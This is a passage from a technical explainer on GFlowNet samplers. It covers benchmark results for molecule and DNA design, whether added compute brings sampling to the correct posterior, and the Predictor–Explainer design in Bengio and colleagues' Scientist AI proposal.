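| Physics simulation | sEH loop with docking, Covid-19 proteins |
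| Laboratory measurements that already existed | Eight-letter DNA sequences |
| Compound made and measured because the sampler proposed it | None of these studies |
| Contribution to an industrial drug or materials programme | None of these studies |

Docking ranks only slightly above a trained predictor. It calculates the fit between molecule and protein, but Gao and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because it takes more computation than the other scores and is still too coarse to reflect a molecule's true activity. The DNA result uses real measurements, but the sampler only had to choose among sequences that biologists had already tested.

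Industry has shown some interest in GFlowNets. The drug company Recursion has a public GFlowNet library, which Tiapkin and colleagues compare with their own. But neither that library nor the results above show that a GFlowNet has found a useful drug.

A convincing laboratory test would give a GFlowNet and a strong competitor, such as REINVENT or a genetic algorithm, the same starting data and the same number of compounds to make, then count how many different kinds of molecule worked. If variety protects against a whole batch failing as well as its proponents claim, the GFlowNet should be more likely to have at least one success, even if its average predicted score is lower.

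## Does more compute bring the sampler to the right posterior?

Scientist AI would average its predictions over sampled theories, so it needs a sampler that draws them in the right proportions, while a chemist can still use one that finds good molecules in the wrong proportions. In their February 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that the right proportions can be expected because the training objective has a single optimum, the posterior. A network that approaches this optimum also approaches the correct probabilities. Training never runs out of examples, because the network generates its own theories. Bengio and colleagues conclude that only computation limits accuracy, and that a larger network will always do better. By contrast, the amount of human data limits a network that imitates human answers.

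Accuracy here means closeness to the posterior. In the protein example, the posterior after four agreeing cells gives a 0.68 chance that B becomes active. The true chance is 0.9 if A drives B and 0.5 otherwise, but more computation cannot change the posterior's 0.68. Bengio and colleagues call the sampler's own error *computational uncertainty*, to distinguish it from the uncertainty that only more data can reduce.

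The argument has five premises: zero loss on every trajectory gives correct sampling, the network is large enough to represent the right policy, the optimizer finds that policy, exploration reaches every mode, and a program can compute the likelihood. Only the first is a theorem that holds without further conditions.

### What the theorems cover

The section on losses gives the proof for trajectory balance. Every optimal solution samples the same distribution, except for questions that condition on an impossible event, which have no posterior. But many different flows produce that distribution, as the two backward policies for the three sets showed, and so do many settings of a network's weights. The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent will find any of them.

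A correct policy also exists for any positive rewards, but it may be too complicated for a network of practical size. In the three-set example, the network had to add element 1 first with probability 5/12, which we calculated by adding up the downstream rewards. For causal graphs on ten variables, the correct probability of the first arrow likewise depends on the rewards of an enormous number of graphs. This probability is a ratio of sums that are too long to calculate, and the network has to estimate it in a single pass.

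Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fit on one page, but strong play takes a large neural network because the consequences of the rules are much harder to work out than the rules are to write down. Likewise, a small network may be unable to weigh even short theories. Their proposal includes no estimate of how fast the required network size grows with the length of the theories.

### Training that levels off below the target

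Shen and colleagues tested how close training gets to the optimum, using targets small enough to list in full. The table shows the samples' average reward as a share of the correct average, over three runs. Where a method reached the correct average, the number in brackets shows how many training rounds it took.

| Task | Objects | Source of the reward | Trajectory balance | With replay | With all three changes |
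|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding to SIX6, a human protein | 65,536 | Laboratory | 98.0% | 97.3% | 100% (4,560) |
| DNA binding to PHO4, a yeast protein | 1,048,576 | Laboratory | 78.3% | 80.2% | 73% |
| Small molecules, electronic property | 58,765 | Trained network | 100% (8,405) | 100% (4,735) | 98.5% |
| Molecules binding to sEH | 34,012,224 | Trained network | 100% (45,840) | 100% (19,390) | 100% (5,570) |

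On the first task, trajectory balance drew 800,000 sequences, about 12 times the number of possible sequences, but its average still levelled off 2% below the target. Another method reached the target in less than a tenth of the rounds, but it did worse than plain trajectory balance on the second task.

The first of the three changes is the replay of high-reward objects described earlier. The second gives the network the state each option would lead to, instead of only the current state. The third is a backward policy that favours construction routes through parts that high-reward objects share.

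To see why the route matters, suppose that DNA sequences of eight letters can grow at either end, and that two good sequences share a four-letter part. A uniform backward policy removes letters from both ends with equal probability, so it reaches the shared part with probability 6/16 if the part is in the middle and 1/16 if it is at one end. If more flow went through that part, the network would more often build other sequences that contain it, including good ones it has never seen. The theorem would still hold, because any backward policy leads to the same target distribution.

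### Generalizing to unseen objects

In a large problem, the network trains on a tiny fraction of the objects, and its probabilities for the rest depend on how well it generalizes. The sEH task is somewhat encouraging, because trajectory balance reached the correct average reward after seeing at most about 2% of the 34 million molecules. This figure assumes that the program drew 16 molecules per round, as it did for the first task. However, as we saw earlier, the average reward is only a weak test of a sampler.

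Trajectory balance succeeded on both tasks where a neural network supplied the reward and fell short on both tasks with laboratory measurements. The size of the space doesn't explain this difference, since the task with the largest space was solvable and one with a much smaller space wasn't. Perhaps one network can easily learn regularities that another network produced, but four tasks are too few to establish this, and the shapes of their target distributions also differ.

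Shen and colleagues point out that generalization is impossible if the reward has no learnable relation to an object's structure. Whether a sampler of theories scales therefore depends partly on whether theories that share parts tend to be similarly credible. Causal graphs suit such a sampler because their log-reward is a sum of one term per variable, so what the network learns about the causes of one variable is useful in many graphs. Broader scientific theories may be less regular, since changing one equation in a theory can ruin its fit to everything else.

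### Theories that nobody has found

Bengio and colleagues compare searching for theories to a visually impaired person searching for mountains with only an altimeter. The person can guess from the terrain where other mountains might be, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every point on the map. The researchers concede that the same is true of theories.

Random steps would eventually reach every theory, but in the earlier example, reaching a mode ten unusual steps away took about 10¹⁹ trajectories, so this guarantee doesn't help in practice.

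Their remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed and let it score each one. This would prevent the most embarrassing omissions, and it takes little computation because scoring a known theory is far easier than finding a new one. It can't help with theories that nobody has thought of, which are the ones a scientific assistant would be most valuable for finding.

### When the likelihood is also an estimate

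A formula gives the likelihood of a causal graph with linear effects. But a theory about a broader subject and the data each describe only part of the world, so the likelihood is a sum over all the possibilities for what they leave out. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine, the network that answers questions, could estimate this sum. Its errors would then enter the sampler's reward.

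They expect these errors to lower the estimated probability of theories whose consequences are hard to compute. Suppose two theories have equal priors, and the data have probability 0.010 under the first and 0.004 under the second. The correct odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of the first theory. If the inference machine finds only a tenth of that theory's likelihood, its estimate is 0.001, and the odds become 4 to 1 against it. A sampler with zero loss would still sample the theories at these wrong odds.

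Bengio and colleagues see a benefit in this bias. The equations of quantum physics are more accurate than the approximations of chemistry, but nobody can solve them for large molecules, so a system with limited computing power does better to use the approximations. This is sensible for making predictions, but it also makes the sampler's target depend on the available computing power, so training no longer converges to one fixed posterior.

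More computation should bring the target closer to the right posterior, provided the inference machine is trained enough on the difficult theories. But it learns from theories that the sampler draws, and the sampler rarely draws a theory that looks bad, so an early underestimate of a theory could persist.

### Faster code and scaling curves

Better software lets researchers do more training on the same hardware. Older GFlowNet libraries typically carry out the construction steps on a CPU and run the neural network on a GPU, so data constantly move between the two. The gfnx library, by Tiapkin and colleagues, compiles the whole training loop to run on one device. The speedup was about 80 times for causal graphs, 55 times for small molecules, between 6 and 21 times for evolutionary trees, depending on the data set, and 5 times for subtrajectory balance on a grid.

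These figures count updates per second. Tiapkin and colleagues report that the faster code samples as well as the older code, but each update improves the network no more than before. The benefit of 80 times as many updates depends on how quickly the error falls with training. If the error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates, it would fall to about a ninth of its previous value. With the tenth root instead, it would fall to about two-thirds. If the error had levelled off, as it did in the yeast DNA task, more updates wouldn't reduce it at all.

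Going from ten variables to eleven multiplies the number of possible causal graphs by about 7,600. If training had to grow in proportion, code that runs 80 times faster wouldn't be enough to add even one variable. The hope is that generalization makes the necessary training grow far more slowly.

Causal graphs would be a good test case for this, because exact algorithms can compute arrow probabilities for up to about 25 variables. One could train networks of several sizes on graphs with 5, 10, 15 and 20 variables, and record how much computation each needs to bring the largest error below, say, 0.01. The 235-billion-parameter language model trained stably with a GFlowNet-style loss, but that doesn't replace these measurements, because its benchmark scores don't show how close it came to its target. For problems too large for exact answers, the flow-consistency test could estimate the error.

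### The Predictor and the Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies in more detail what Scientist AI would need from inference. A network called the *Predictor* takes a question and its context, written as true-or-false statements, and estimates the posterior probability that the answer is yes. A second network, the *Explainer*, proposes a few unobserved statements that might explain the context, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. Neither network has to write out a complete theory of the subject, so the design may be easier to scale than the samplers of whole theories that researchers have tried so far.

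The system stores most sources as records of what someone claimed. If a paper asserts that A drives B, the data contain "this paper claimed that A drives B", and the Explainer must include "A drives B" as one possible explanation for that record. This is meant to separate what people write from what is true. It could correct the language model's mistake of favouring "A drives B" 18 to 1 because the claim appeared so often in its training text.

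Suppose three papers claim that A drives B. Each paper that did its own experiment is right 80% of the time, and before reading them we consider "A drives B" and "B drives A" equally likely. If the papers are independent, the probability that A drives B is 0.98. If the second and third merely copied the first, it is 0.80. The Explainer might propose the statement "the later papers copied the first", which we can call *z*. The Predictor then draws a truth value for *z* many times and averages its answers:

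$$Q(y\mid x)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q(y\mid x,z_k)$$

Here Q is the Predictor's probability, *x* is the context, *y* is "A drives B", and z₁, …, z_K are the drawn truth values. If copying had a prior probability of 0.5, its posterior probability is 0.66, because three papers are more likely to agree if two of them are copies. The average is then 0.66 × 0.80 + 0.34 × 0.98, or about 0.86.

The design requires only a loss that is zero when the Predictor's answers equal the posterior probabilities and positive otherwise. It doesn't prescribe a GFlowNet loss, and GFlowNets appear only in citations, which include DAG-GFlowNet as an early implementation and work by Hu and colleagues on sampling reasoning steps.

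Someone still has to find a loss that a program can compute. An obvious candidate is the loss for training a network to answer questions from sampled theories, as described in the section on richer theories. But this loss has the required optimum only if the samples already come from the posterior, so the network inherits the sampler's errors.

### Approximation error in the 2026 design

The claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Bengio and colleagues assume without proof that, as training continues, the share of questions on which the Predictor's error exceeds a shrinking tolerance goes to zero. For statements that follow logically from the data, they argue that the Predictor approaches the posterior because the loss has a unique minimum there, but this also assumes that the optimizer reaches the minimum.

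The assumption implies a result about overconfidence. An answer counts as overconfident if the Predictor gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior probability is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior probability is above 0.10. Any such answer is off by more than 0.05, so if errors of that size become vanishingly rare, overconfident answers do too. The result applies to the mix of questions that users ask, so the Predictor may remain overconfident on unusual ones.

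With finite training, the design relies on safety margins. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.03 and a decision requires a probability below 0.10, the system should accept only answers below 0.07. It should decline to answer when its uncertainty is large. Averaging over more explanations should also reduce the error.

These measures work well against small random errors, but much less well when the Explainer misses an explanation. If it doesn't propose that the later papers copied the first, and the Predictor treats the papers as independent, every draw and their average will be 0.98, while the correct answer is 0.86. Because the draws agree, comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and a margin of 0.03 is far too small to cover it. Setting a suitable margin requires a reliable estimate of the error, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

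The paper reports no experiments. It suggests fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective as a trial, although the actual design would start from an untrained network. It also suggests testing whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question, and whether it distinguishes a claim from the fact that someone made it. These tests would show whether the Predictor interprets statements correctly. To measure how close its probabilities are to the posterior, researchers would also need questions with known posterior probabilities, such as questions about causal graphs on five variables.
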